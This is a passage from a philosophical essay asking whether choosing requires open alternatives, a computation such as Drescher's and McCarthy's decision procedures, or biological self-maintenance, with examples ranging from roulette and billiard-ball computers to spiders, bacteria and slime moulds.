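List anticipated the charge that he was using our ignorance to define free will into existence. He replied that beliefs and desires also appear only at the higher level, and few people doubt that they are real. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only physics describes what is real. It is less convincing against *No Easy Compatibilism*, whose argument doesn't depend on denying that the customer's beliefs and desires are real. The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when we ask what she could have done. List holds fixed her psychological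 state and her surroundings, as people usually do in everyday talk, while his critics hold fixed every physical detail. We can't choose between these approaches using physics alone.

### The roulette ball

If List is right about what to hold fixed, his argument would also apply to a roulette ball. Everyone at the table sees the ball circling the rim at a certain speed. Many physical states fit what they see, differing very slightly in the ball's speed, spin and position. Perhaps one of these leads to 17 and another to 20. At the level of what people can see, the ball has several possible futures even if the physics is deterministic, but it doesn't choose between them.

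A loose enough description of billiard balls also allows more than one future. "The player broke hard" fits a huge number of physical states that would scatter the balls in very different ways. If having more than one possible future at a higher level of description were enough for choice, each ball would be choosing where to go.

List does not claim that alternative possibilities are enough for free will. He says the same model can show how chance emerges in a deterministic world, which describes roulette much better. In *Free will, determinism, and chance*, on his website, he says free will requires intentional agency, the possibility of doing otherwise, and causal control over one's actions. Graham (2020), reviewing List's book *Why Free Will Is Real*, says List takes the three together to be sufficient as well as necessary.

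The roulette ball can meet only the requirement of being able to do otherwise. We can explain where it landed without supposing that it wanted 17, and it has no intention that could have controlled its path. The customer orders coffee because she prefers it, and she would have asked for tea if she had preferred that.

List separates what is possible for an agent from what is rational for that agent, which answers the worry that her order is a fluke because her psychological state left both drinks possible. Martin Luther reportedly said "here I stand; I can do no other" when he reaffirmed his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but that only reaffirming it fitted his beliefs and values. A roulette ball has no beliefs or values that could make landing on 17 more rational than landing on 20.

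List's forks therefore answer the objection that people have only one option, but people differ from balls in having agency and control, not in having forks. A philosopher who thinks agency and control are sufficient for choice doesn't need the forks.

### Steward's spider

Helen Steward thinks that choice requires alternatives that remain open even when the physical details are fixed. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses rusting iron to explain why lifeless things are not true agents. We could equally well say that oxygen and water act on the iron or that the iron acts on them, and once they are together, rusting is inevitable. Steward borrows a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus and says that such things have only one-way powers. An agent, in her sense, has two-way powers, even if its conditions stay the same.

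Reid thought this kind of power required a will, and many philosophers have credited it only to human beings. Steward thinks many animals have it. A dog can decide whether to urinate now or run after a stick, and even a spider may decide where to build its web. She also gives the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one in an Australian rainforest as it tried and failed to lure another spider out of the centre of its web. The *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, then reappeared on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread, and swung in to eat its prey. Steward says that instinct gives *Portia* the goal of catching spiders, but that *Portia* settles how to do it on the spot.

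As List explains Steward's argument, acting means settling a matter that was previously open. Determinism seems to leave the spider *Portia* no such matter to settle, because the distant past and the laws of nature had already fixed that it would go round by the rock. Steward calls her view agency incompatibilism. It goes further than the familiar claim that determinism rules out free will, because it implies that in a deterministic world dogs and spiders don't act at all.

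Steward and Murphy agree that if determinism is true and physical causes fix everything, there is no deep difference between a spider and a billiard ball. Murphy concludes that they differ only in complexity. Steward thinks that animals are plainly agents, so she rejects determinism.

*Portia*'s detour gives Steward good evidence of planning, but not evidence that the same spider, with its nervous system in exactly the same state, could have given up and gone elsewhere. A program that looks ahead, like the warehouse robot's, might find a similar detour without any random steps. If "the same conditions" means only the same surroundings, two-way powers are compatible with determinism, since a less hungry spider on the same branch might well have given up. Steward needs the conditions to include everything inside the spider as well. She appeals to how things seem to someone about to raise an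 arm, but Spinoza's stone would also feel that its motion was up to it.

Karin Boxer replies to Steward that acting doesn't have to close off possibilities that were previously open. List thinks this weakens the idea of agency too much, but he also doubts that indeterminism would give Steward the kind of agency she wants. If a random quantum event in the spider's brain sent it left instead of right, chance, rather than the spider, would have settled the matter. Steward therefore needs determinism to be false and the animal itself to settle what happens. A billiard ball that a chance event might nudge off course would also have two possible futures, but it wouldn't be choosing between them.

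## The view that choosing is a computation, whatever carries it out

The American computer scientist Gary Drescher thinks choosing is a kind of calculation, like adding up a bill. On his view, anything that carries out the calculation chooses, whether it is made of nerve cells, silicon or, in principle, billiard balls. Unlike Steward, he doesn't think a choice requires a physically open future or an animal that settles how that future goes.

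### The fruit and the cliff

Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, asked his audience to imagine a small world inside a computer. The program sets the starting conditions and the rule for everything that happens next, so the world's history can go only one way. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, then moves right because its preferences give the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one. Drescher thinks people choose in much the same way. He defines choosing as "selecting an action according to the desirability of what would be the case" if the agent took that action.

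Drescher gives no scores, but with some invented ones the procedure looks like this:

1. List the moves, which are left and right.
2. Predict the result of each. Moving right would get the fruit, and moving left would end in a fall.
3. Score the results, with +5 for the fruit and −100 for the fall.
4. Make the move with the best score, which is right.

The rule behind step 3 is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number.

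A second machine has no list, predictions or scores, and always moves right. Nobody watching could tell the two machines apart until someone swaps the fruit and the cliff. The first machine then predicts +5 for left and −100 for right, and moves left, while the second still moves right and goes over the cliff.

The swap doesn't identify every machine that lacks the procedure. A third machine that followed the rule "move towards the fruit" would pass it too. But suppose the machines can also stand still, for a score of 0, and the fruit has gone bad and is now worth −20. Once the first machine has the new number, it stands still, while the third keeps heading for the fruit until someone rewrites its rule.

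Drescher calls it a non sequitur to object that the agent made no real choice because the program had already fixed what it would do. A computer still adds a list of numbers when the total is fixed in advance. Clark (2006), in a review of Drescher's book *Good and Real*, quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if it was always going to.

These comparisons show that a process can really take place when its outcome is fixed, but not that choosing is such a process. Steward could agree that the motor really spins and still say that choosing, unlike spinning, means settling something that was open.

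Drescher's better argument is that the calculation affects what the agent does. The agent stays away from the cliff because it worked out what would happen if it moved left. Unlike Spinoza's stone, which would have followed the same path without its thoughts, this agent would have moved differently without the calculation. An agent that reasoned "nothing can change what is going to happen, so there is no point in doing anything" would miss the fruit. Drescher adds that anyone designing agents to reach their goals would build the procedure in, and that natural selection would favour it.

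The definition depends heavily on the words "would be", and Drescher admits that he has no full theory of them. In one example, he assumes determinism and imagines a property that the whole universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws of nature, applied to its state then, imply that his right hand is in the air now. So if he raises his hand, the universe had that property, and otherwise it did not. Drescher agrees that he can neither change nor cause the past, but his use of "would be" leads him to the strange conclusion that he has exactly as much choice about that ancient property as about his hand.

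Drescher uses the same reasoning on Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing. A very reliable predictor has put the million in only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave behind a visible thousand dollars. Drescher would leave the thousand, although his decision cannot affect what is already in the box. Many people think it is rational to take the thousand as well, and they could fairly say that Drescher has stretched the idea of having a choice too far. The example of the agent by the cliff doesn't depend on this broader idea of choice, since moving right causes the agent to get the fruit in the ordinary way.

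### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, arrived at nearly the same account. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the mechanism of action into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the most preferable action and does it. McCarthy wrote this in a logical notation in which Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if someone does action a in situation s. Slightly simplified, his rule for two actions is:

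Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

The actor then takes the action that Choose selects. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with 2 million dollars and the other with 1 million. It follows logically that John takes the first action.

Result by itself covers both actions and leaves open which one John will take, so it branches. Once Choose is added, only one action can follow. The alternatives therefore belong to the theory John uses to decide, and his world can have a single future. List also placed the alternatives outside physics, but in the psychologist's description of a person, whereas McCarthy places them in the person's own calculation.

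McCarthy called this a simple kind of free will. A chess program has it because it goes through the available moves and compares what each would lead to. Anything that reacts directly to its situation does not. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly is probably not comparing the outcomes of striking and not striking, and blinking involves no comparison either. McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour qualified, so Steward's spiders and dogs would mostly fail his test. He also thought that people often practise a skill so that they can react without comparing options.

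Whether a system chooses, on this view, depends on what happens inside it. One program can play noughts and crosses by looking ahead, while another can look up each move in a table, because the game has so few positions. McCarthy says that only the first has free will in his sense, even if the two play identically. Somebody had to work out the table's entries, and if that involved comparing moves, the comparing happened before the game began. This would explain how the second program can play the same moves without choosing them, odd as that sounds.

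McCarthy suggested an experiment for animals in which an ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize bounces off a baffle, either to the ape or to a rival. With one baffle, the ape could learn which way to push for each setting. With six baffles, each set one of two ways, there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that it is working out the bounces in its head. The layout would have to rule out shortcuts, such as watching only the last baffle.

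In an essay that opens "I can, but I won't", McCarthy (2000) defines "can" for a deterministic system. He divides the system into parts that send signals to one another. To find out what one part can do, he replaces its outgoing signals with each possible sequence of signals in turn and sees what results.

His example has three parts, each of which starts in state 0. At every step, part 2 adds to its state the number part 1 sends plus twice the number part 3 sends. Part 1 always sends 2 at the first step, so part 2 jumps from 0 to 2. Its state can never decrease, so it will never be 1. But if part 1 had sent 1, part 2 would have gone to state 1. McCarthy says that part 1 *can* put part 2 in state 1 but won't. Part 3 can't, because the 2 from part 1 puts part 2 past state 1 whatever part 3 sends.

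This definition gives "can" an exact meaning without requiring any gap in the laws, but it counts a great many things as possible. McCarthy points out that it depends on a part's position in the system, not on what the part is like inside. If we treat a man's joint movements as the outputs we can vary, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of those movements would take him over. He can't if we vary only the nerve signals that reach his muscles. By the first kind of test, a billiard ball can drop into any of the six pockets, because we can replace its actual motion with any other.

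McCarthy didn't think that "can" was enough for free will. He ascribed a little free will to the chess program because it considers its alternatives, and none to a car. Like the car, a billiard ball doesn't consider alternatives, so by his standard it has no free will either.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tries to explain where the feeling of having alternatives comes from. He starts with a simple planning program that has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. Without carrying out any of the actions, the program searches forwards from the start and labels every state to which it has found a route as "reachable". If it starts in San Jose, has found a route to San Francisco, and has driving from there to Berkeley as one of its actions, it labels Berkeley reachable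 too. If it labels the goal reachable, it has a plan.

Yudkowsky thinks human brains do something similar, and that "I could get there" is how the label feels from the inside. The actions themselves get the label automatically, because the search has to start from them. So a man at the edge of a cliff can truthfully say that he could step off, meaning that he would if he wanted to. It may also be physically impossible that he will step off, because his brain will never settle on wanting to. The two statements sound contradictory only if "could" means "physically possible".

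The search also has to evaluate the alternatives that it will reject. To find the best action, it has to work out what would happen if it took A, and then what would happen if it took B. The program will take only one of these actions, and which one isn't settled until it has compared them. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky stated his conclusion: "Choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently."

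In a reply, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that people's actual thinking might never list most of the things they could do, so the label "reachable" can't apply only to options someone has considered. This seems right. Someone at a cliff edge may never consider jumping, but they could still jump. Yudkowsky's account works better if "reachable" covers any option the search would find if it were run.

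Another commenter compared people to Mars. Someone who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some, he could still insist that Mars could be anywhere "if it wanted to", but this means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. The objection applies just as well to a billiard ball that could have gone into the other pocket if it had wanted to. But "if he wanted to" does describe something in the man at the cliff, because his wants feed into his search, and different wants would lead the same search to a different action. Neither Mars nor the ball has such a search.

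Yudkowsky's earlier post *Timeless Control* (2008) describes a rock rolling down a hill. Left alone, the rock would reach the bottom. Once somebody stops it halfway, it would stay there if left alone. On this account, control means changing what would have happened otherwise, which people can do even if the whole history of the world, including their own interventions, is fixed. A billiard ball also changes what would have happened to every ball it hits, so control of this kind isn't enough for choice either.

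The same post has an argument aimed at people like Steward. Suppose someone freely rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30. By 7:30 the rescue is in the past and nothing can alter it, yet no one concludes that the rescuer had no choice. Yudkowsky asks why a fixed future should rule out tomorrow's choices if a fixed past doesn't rule out yesterday's. Steward can reply that the matter was still open at 6:30, which is the time that counts. The argument shows that being fixed from the standpoint of some other moment isn't enough to rule out choice, but it doesn't show that an act fixed beforehand can still be a choice.

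### A computer made of billiard balls

If choosing is a computation, it shouldn't matter what does the computing. In *Conservative Logic* (1982), Fredkin and Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that colliding balls can compute. They were interested in computers that waste no energy, and wanted a model that was reversible, as the laws of physics are. Their balls are all alike, lose no energy when they collide, and roll at the same speed on a flat surface with fixed walls called mirrors. The presence of a ball at a given place and time stands for 1, and its absence stands for 0.

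The basic part is a place where two paths, A and B, cross at a right angle. Each path may or may not carry a ball. A ball that arrives alone rolls straight through, but two that arrive at the same moment knock each other off course.

| Ball on A? | Ball on B? | A's straight exit | B's straight exit | Two deflected exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Yes | No | Ball | Empty | Empty |
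| No | Yes | Empty | Ball | Empty |
| Yes | Yes | Empty | Empty | A ball at each |

A ball comes out of a deflected exit only if balls entered on both A and B, so these exits carry "A and B". A's straight exit carries "A and not B", and B's carries "B and not A". This works only because the balls have width. The collision makes them swap velocities, and if they were points, the result would look as though each had passed through the other. Because they touch before their centres meet, the deflected balls leave on paths slightly to one side of the straight ones.

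If a ball always arrives on A, the crossing computes "not B", because A's straight exit has a ball exactly when B has none. It also makes two copies of B, because each deflected exit has a ball exactly when B does. "And" and "not" together are enough to build every other logical operation. For instance, "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)".

Mirrors serve as wiring by turning a ball's path, shifting it sideways, or lengthening it so that the ball reaches the next crossing on time. A looped path can keep a ball circulating, which serves as memory. An ordinary computer consists of logical operations, copying, wires and memory, and Fredkin and Toffoli showed how to replace the parts of any ordinary digital circuit one by one with parts of this kind. With enough space, a table could run any program that an ordinary computer can. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular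 computers* (2021) reports that Andrew Ressler designed a whole processor this way for a master's thesis.

Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, gives an example of what such a table could do. Balls start together from some of seven positions, where a ball stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The first five positions give a number in binary, and the last two are always 01. The same number comes out at the far side, followed by 10 if it is prime and 01 if it is not. To test 13, which is 01101 in binary, someone would fire balls from positions two, three, five and seven. Balls would emerge at positions two, three, five and six, showing that 13 is prime, although no single ball is prime or tests for primality.

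Later work reduced the number of moving balls. *PSPACE-Completeness of Reversible Deterministic Systems* (2022) gives a design in which only two balls ever move at once, so signals from distant parts of the table no longer have to be synchronized. In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved that a single moving point is enough if the walls have the right shape. The point's exact position encodes all the data, and bouncing off the walls changes that position as each step of the program requires. Therefore no general method can tell, for every starting point on such a table, whether the path will ever repeat, even though each bounce is determined. Such a table can't be built, because its walls need infinitely many tiny ripples.

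Real balls would drift off course even in the original design. A ball slightly off its path hits the other ball at a slightly different spot and leaves at a slightly wrong angle, so the error grows with each collision. Bennett estimated that it roughly doubles each time. At that rate, an error of one part in 10¹⁵ would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, after 50 collisions, which is enough to swamp the signal. Even with perfect balls on a perfect table, the changing gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions. Someone would have to correct the balls every few collisions, which uses energy, and this was a serious drawback for Fredkin and Toffoli's purposes. It matters less for the question of choice, since a table with corrections could still run the program.

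### What does the choosing?

Suppose somebody builds a table to steer the agent by the cliff. A ball enters along one path if the fruit is on the right, and no ball enters if it is on the left. That path could run straight to an exit marked "move right", with "move left" as the default when no ball arrives. The agent would then always get the fruit without any balls colliding on the table. By McCarthy's standard this table chooses nothing, because it is just the machine that moves towards the fruit, built from one groove.

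A table that ran Drescher's procedure would need much more. Some balls would have to represent the predicted result of moving right, and others the predicted result of moving left. More balls would encode the two scores in binary, and a set of crossings would compare the scores and send a ball to one exit or the other. Changing a few balls in the stored score for fruit could then make the agent move the other way.

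On this view, the whole table chooses, including all its balls and mirrors, though no single ball does. A computer can likewise play chess although none of its transistors can. Each ball goes straight until it hits something, and what it stands for depends entirely on where it is. A ball that means "1" in the score for fruit would mean something different on the next path over. Miranda and Ramos's table is a slightly harder case because it has only one moving ball, but that ball doesn't choose by itself either. If it moved between ordinary straight walls, it would not be running the program, so the walls contribute at least as much as the ball does.

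All this assumes that the scores really belong to the table. What would justify attributing them to the table, or to anything else, is a separate question.

### Running a program without understanding it

The philosopher John Searle would deny that the table chooses anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for matching one set of symbols with another. By following the rules, he produces answers so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his conclusion that no computer understands Chinese just by running the program, because running it gives the computer nothing that the man in the room lacks.

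The same argument applies to choosing. Suppose the man has rules for handling two squiggles, one of which stands for fruit and the other for a fall off a cliff. He looks up a number for each, compares the numbers and passes out a slip of paper, and the agent outside moves right. He has carried out every step of the procedure, but he has not chosen the fruit over the fall, because he has no idea that either is involved.

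The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's answer to critics who wanted to connect the room to the world by putting the program in a robot. Searle replies that some of the symbols he receives might come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out might move the robot's legs, but he would still understand only the rules for shuffling symbols.

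Drescher's side can reply that the man is only a part of the system, like one ball on the table, and that nobody claimed a part does the choosing. Searle thought this reply hopeless. He said he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think his head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands. It is hard to see what could settle this, since both sides can give the same description of every step the man takes.

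This view can answer Searle more directly about choosing than about understanding. A pocket calculator really adds, though it understands nothing about numbers, and Yudkowsky says that a choice is a choice "just as much as a calculator is adding numbers". If choosing is like adding, then anything that runs the procedure chooses, and Searle's point about understanding is true but has no bearing on whether a system chooses.

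Drescher's two comparisons have different implications for simulated choice, because a simulated addition gives a real total but a simulated motor exerts no force on anything. Drescher used both to make a point about determinism, which either one supports. Searle would say that choosing is like the motor, because he holds that mental states depend on the causal powers of the brain and that running a program isn't enough to supply them.

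Which comparison fits depends on whether a chooser has to grasp what its options are. The best argument for requiring a mind was that a chooser must take more than one course to be open to it. The table has balls that stand for each course, and their state affects what happens next. If that counts as taking the courses to be open, the table chooses. But if the chooser has to believe that they are open, as a shopper believes that there are two tins on the shelf, Searle's argument gives a reason to doubt that the table has such a belief. The argument gives no reason to think that the procedure is unnecessary, so someone who accepts it can still say that an ordinary billiard ball doesn't choose because it doesn't carry out the procedure.

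### The rock that runs every program

Another objection is that the view may be empty, because any physical object might count as choosing. Fredkin and Toffoli remark in passing that any set of moving bodies can be regarded as computing something, if only its own future. In this sense, an ordinary billiard ball computes where it will be a second from now by going there. This is a problem for the view only if choosing consists of that computation. But the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, the ball might also be running Drescher's procedure.

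*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument using a rock over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings are always altering it slightly. Its states in the seven successive minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. A program that alternates between two states, A and B, runs through the sequence ABABABA. If "A" stands for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" stands for s₂, s₄ or s₆, then under that translation the rock has gone through ABABABA too. With a different translation, the same can be shown for any other program of this kind that takes no input.

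Chalmers replied that the rock has only matched one run of the program. An object runs a program only if being in the state that stands for A would lead it into the state that stands for B, however it had reached the first state. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that the translation doesn't cover. Programs also include instructions that a particular run never uses. If this program also had a rule that C leads to D, it would have to be true that the rock would go from C to D if it were in C, but the translation doesn't match any state of the rock to C.

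Chalmers then found a way around his own reply. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. A scratch on the rock could serve as the dial. When the dial is at its first setting, the clock's states can stand for the run that actually happened. At the second setting, they can stand for a run that starts from C, and further settings can cover the remaining instructions. All the "would" statements are then true, even though the object only goes through its clock's sequence of states.

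That loophole applies to programs that take no input, but Drescher's procedure has to register where the fruit is. A real implementation must therefore also be able to respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive. The agent by the cliff passes this test, because it would have gone left if the fruit had been on the left. A rock fails, as does the machine that always moves right, because it would stay still even if the fruit and the cliff beside it were swapped. An ordinary billiard ball also fails, because it will roll off the edge of a table whatever lies at the bottom. The billiard-ball computer passes, because removing an input ball changes which collisions happen and where the last ball comes out.

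Correct responses are still not quite enough, as the machine that moves towards the fruit showed. It helps to add Bennett's condition, taken from Toffoli, that separate items in the computation should correspond to separate physical features of the machine. The predictions for left and right and the two scores would each need their own place in the machine, so that someone could change one without changing the others.

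Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, thinks the rock example has a simpler problem. An engineer can say which voltages in a chip count as 1 before anyone runs a program, and the answer stays the same for every program. With Putnam's rock, someone has to know how the run went before writing the translation, so all the computing happens in writing the translation. The billiard table is like the chip, because a ball counts as 1 before any ball moves.

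In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) falls back on a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as any given program with a given input. He concludes that running a program can't explain feelings or visual experiences. This has some appeal, because it would be strange if whether someone is in pain now depended on how they would have responded to something that never happened. Choosing is different, because saying that the agent chose the fruit implies something about what it would have done if the fruit had been on the other side.

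## The view that living things choose without minds

A programmer has to assign the score that Drescher's agent gets for falling off the cliff, but starving is bad for a bacterium without anyone scoring it. Nothing is bad for a billiard ball in this way. Some biologists and philosophers think this matters more than whether something has a mind or runs a program. They hold that a living thing has goals of its own because it must keep doing things to stay in existence, and that doing those things counts as acting, but they disagree about whether it also chooses.

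### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those exchanges by a norm of its own (normativity). A norm here is a standard that the agent can meet or fail to meet.

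Individuality matters because anyone can treat a group of objects as one system. A table, a pen and a lamp are a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell makes the membrane that separates it from the water outside, so it has a boundary whether or not anyone describes it.

Asymmetry is harder to define, because physics treats the two sides of an interaction alike, as it does two colliding balls. Defining the agent as the side that supplies the energy has trouble with a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. Gliding still seems to be something the bird does. Statistical signs of which side is influencing the other may not identify the agent either, because after the first split second, someone diving off a cliff moves through the air much like someone who has fallen off it.

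Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its environment, and p for some of the conditions that govern how they interact. Slightly simplified, their equations are:

dS/dt = F(S, E, p)

dE/dt = G(S, E, p)

Δp = H(S)

The equations for S and E have the same form, so the asymmetry comes only from the equation for p. While a diver stands on the cliff, the rock pushes up on her feet as hard as her feet push down. Then her muscles move and change p from standing to falling, and gravity pulls her down. When a walker slips off the same cliff, a loose stone changes p. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp because, according to the paper, what counts as p is often up to whoever builds the model.

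Agency also requires a norm. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they aren't directed at anything, so they can't succeed or fail. A norm without asymmetry isn't enough either. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother moves closer to warm it, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets all three conditions.

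### Why staying in existence might provide a goal

A cell would soon fall apart if it stopped doing anything, whereas a billiard ball can lie in a drawer for a century and still be a billiard ball. The cell's membrane keeps the chemicals inside close enough together to react, and the reactions produce the materials that repair the membrane. This is self-maintenance, in which each process in a network depends on others to keep going and helps to sustain others.

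On this view, self-maintenance gives a system a goal. The system can exist only under certain conditions, so some changes, such as running out of sugar, threaten it and others help it. If it also responds in ways that keep it within those conditions, its responses can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

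A thermostat's standard comes from whoever set it, and the thermostat is unharmed if the room stays cold. A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl has no standard. It is reaching equilibrium, a state that does not change unless something disturbs it. A cell that reached equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria.

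One could object that a condition for lasting isn't by itself a norm. A snowman lasts only while the air is cold, but it isn't failing at anything when it melts. The defender can reply that a cell does a great deal to stay alive, unlike the snowman, which does nothing to stay cold. This reply seems right, but it means the cell's goal comes from its responses as well as its fragility.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a rough test for which biological things are candidates for having goals. The test is to imagine moving the thing to a random place elsewhere in its normal surroundings. A honeybee colony would usually carry on and reproduce, as beekeepers know from moving hives. A heart moved elsewhere in the body would die unless a surgeon reconnected it. So "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful summary, but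 if either the heart or the whole animal has a goal, it is the animal.

Self-maintenance may also account for too few of an organism's goals. Riccardo Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, argues that self-maintenance can ground goals without conflicting with physics, as long as the goal is to keep a stable organisation going. Development is harder to explain this way. A tadpole changes its organisation as it becomes a frog, so the account needs a description of what stays the same while the parts and their relations change.

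### How a bacterium finds food

An *E. coli* cell swims in straight stretches, which biologists call runs, separated by tumbles. When the rotary motors that drive its filaments all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a microscope that kept each one in view. Runs lasted about 0.9 seconds on average and tumbles about 0.14 seconds. The cell's direction changed by an average of 68 degrees between runs, compared with 90 degrees for completely random turns.

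A cell only about two micrometres long could learn little by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed, also in 1972, that bacteria compare concentrations over time. When they suddenly mixed bacteria into liquid with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractive chemical, the cells stopped tumbling for a while and swam smoothly, although no direction was better than any other. When the concentration suddenly dropped, the cells tumbled more. Berg and others later found that a cell in effect compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

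The mechanism works like this:

1. Molecules of an attractive substance, such as the amino acid serine, bind to receptors on the cell.
2. Binding quickly lowers the level of a signal inside the cell that makes the motors turn clockwise.
3. A slower reaction adjusts the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The state of the receptors therefore acts as a short record of the recent concentration.
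4. If the concentration is still rising, the signal stays below its usual level, so a tumble is less likely and the run continues. If the concentration is falling, the signal rises and the cell tumbles sooner.
5. After a tumble, the cell sets off in a new direction, and the process repeats.

A small difference in run length is enough to move a cell towards food. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs brings it 30 − 20 = 10 micrometres closer.

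Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell registers only one quantity rising and falling over time, with no information about where the cell is or how far it has moved. The cell never compares two directions, and nothing in it represents "left" or the place it would reach by going left. McCarthy would say it reacts directly to its situation, like the frog flicking out its tongue.

Even the link to self-maintenance is weaker than it seems. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because its receptors respond to the chemical rather than to its benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open what to say about a mechanism that helps the organism but, like a reflex, works independently of the rest of it. Much of *E. coli*'s behaviour is closer to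 a reflex than to their example, though it still keeps the cell fed in most of the places where bacteria live.

### A slime mould offered three patches of oatmeal

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a better candidate for a chooser. It is a single cell, large enough to see without a microscope, with many nuclei and no nerves. It creeps over surfaces, engulfs food and avoids bright light, which harms it.

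In an experiment published in 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds patches of oatmeal that differed in strength and lighting. With a 5 per cent patch in the light and a 3 per cent patch in the dark, the slime moulds went to each about equally often. The experimenters then added a 1 per cent patch in the dark, which was plainly worse than the 3 per cent patch. The slime moulds now clearly favoured the 3 per cent patch over the 5 per cent one, even though neither of those patches had changed.

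If each patch had a fixed value for the slime mould, adding a poor third patch would not have changed how it ranked the other two. The result suggests that its response to one patch depends on what else is available, so unlike the bacterium, it seems to compare its options. Shoppers show the same pattern when a bad third product makes a similar but better one look more attractive. This doesn't show that slime moulds think. The edges of the cell pulse faster where they touch food, so the comparison may be nothing more than parts of the cell pulling against one another.

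### A ball, a flame, a hurricane and a droplet

The billiard ball meets none of the three conditions. Forces between its molecules hold it together, as they do in any pebble, but the ball does nothing to renew its material or its surface. In a collision, it never changes the conditions of the interaction, whereas the diver does so by jumping. It also has no norm of its own, so when it misses the pocket, only the player has failed.

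Some lifeless things come closer. Applying the conditions to them gives roughly these results:

| System | Marks itself off? | Changes the conditions of its exchanges? | Regulates by its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard ball | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Partly | No | No |
| Hurricane | Partly | No | No |
| Swimming oil droplet | Partly | Partly | No |
| Bacterium swimming to feed itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

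The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns and gives off more heat, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. The flame therefore helps keep itself burning, whereas a billiard ball does nothing to keep itself going. But when the wax runs low, the flame can't change its behaviour, and it goes out. The philosopher Mark Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, which also keeps itself going but can switch between swimming straight and tumbling as its situation changes.

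A hurricane is similar on a much larger scale. Water evaporates from a warm sea and condenses higher up, which releases heat. The warm air rises, more air rushes in below, and the stronger wind speeds up evaporation. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) grants that a hurricane, like an organism, is an organised state with matter and energy constantly flowing through it, but says that hurricanes "just are". The three conditions give a reason to treat hurricanes and organisms differently. A hurricane is steered mostly by the surrounding winds, and if it drifts over cold water, it weakens without turning back. Its own winds can even end it sooner by stirring up cold water from below. Murphy was right that hurricanes and amoebas both change course, but only the amoeba does so in a way that tends to keep it going.

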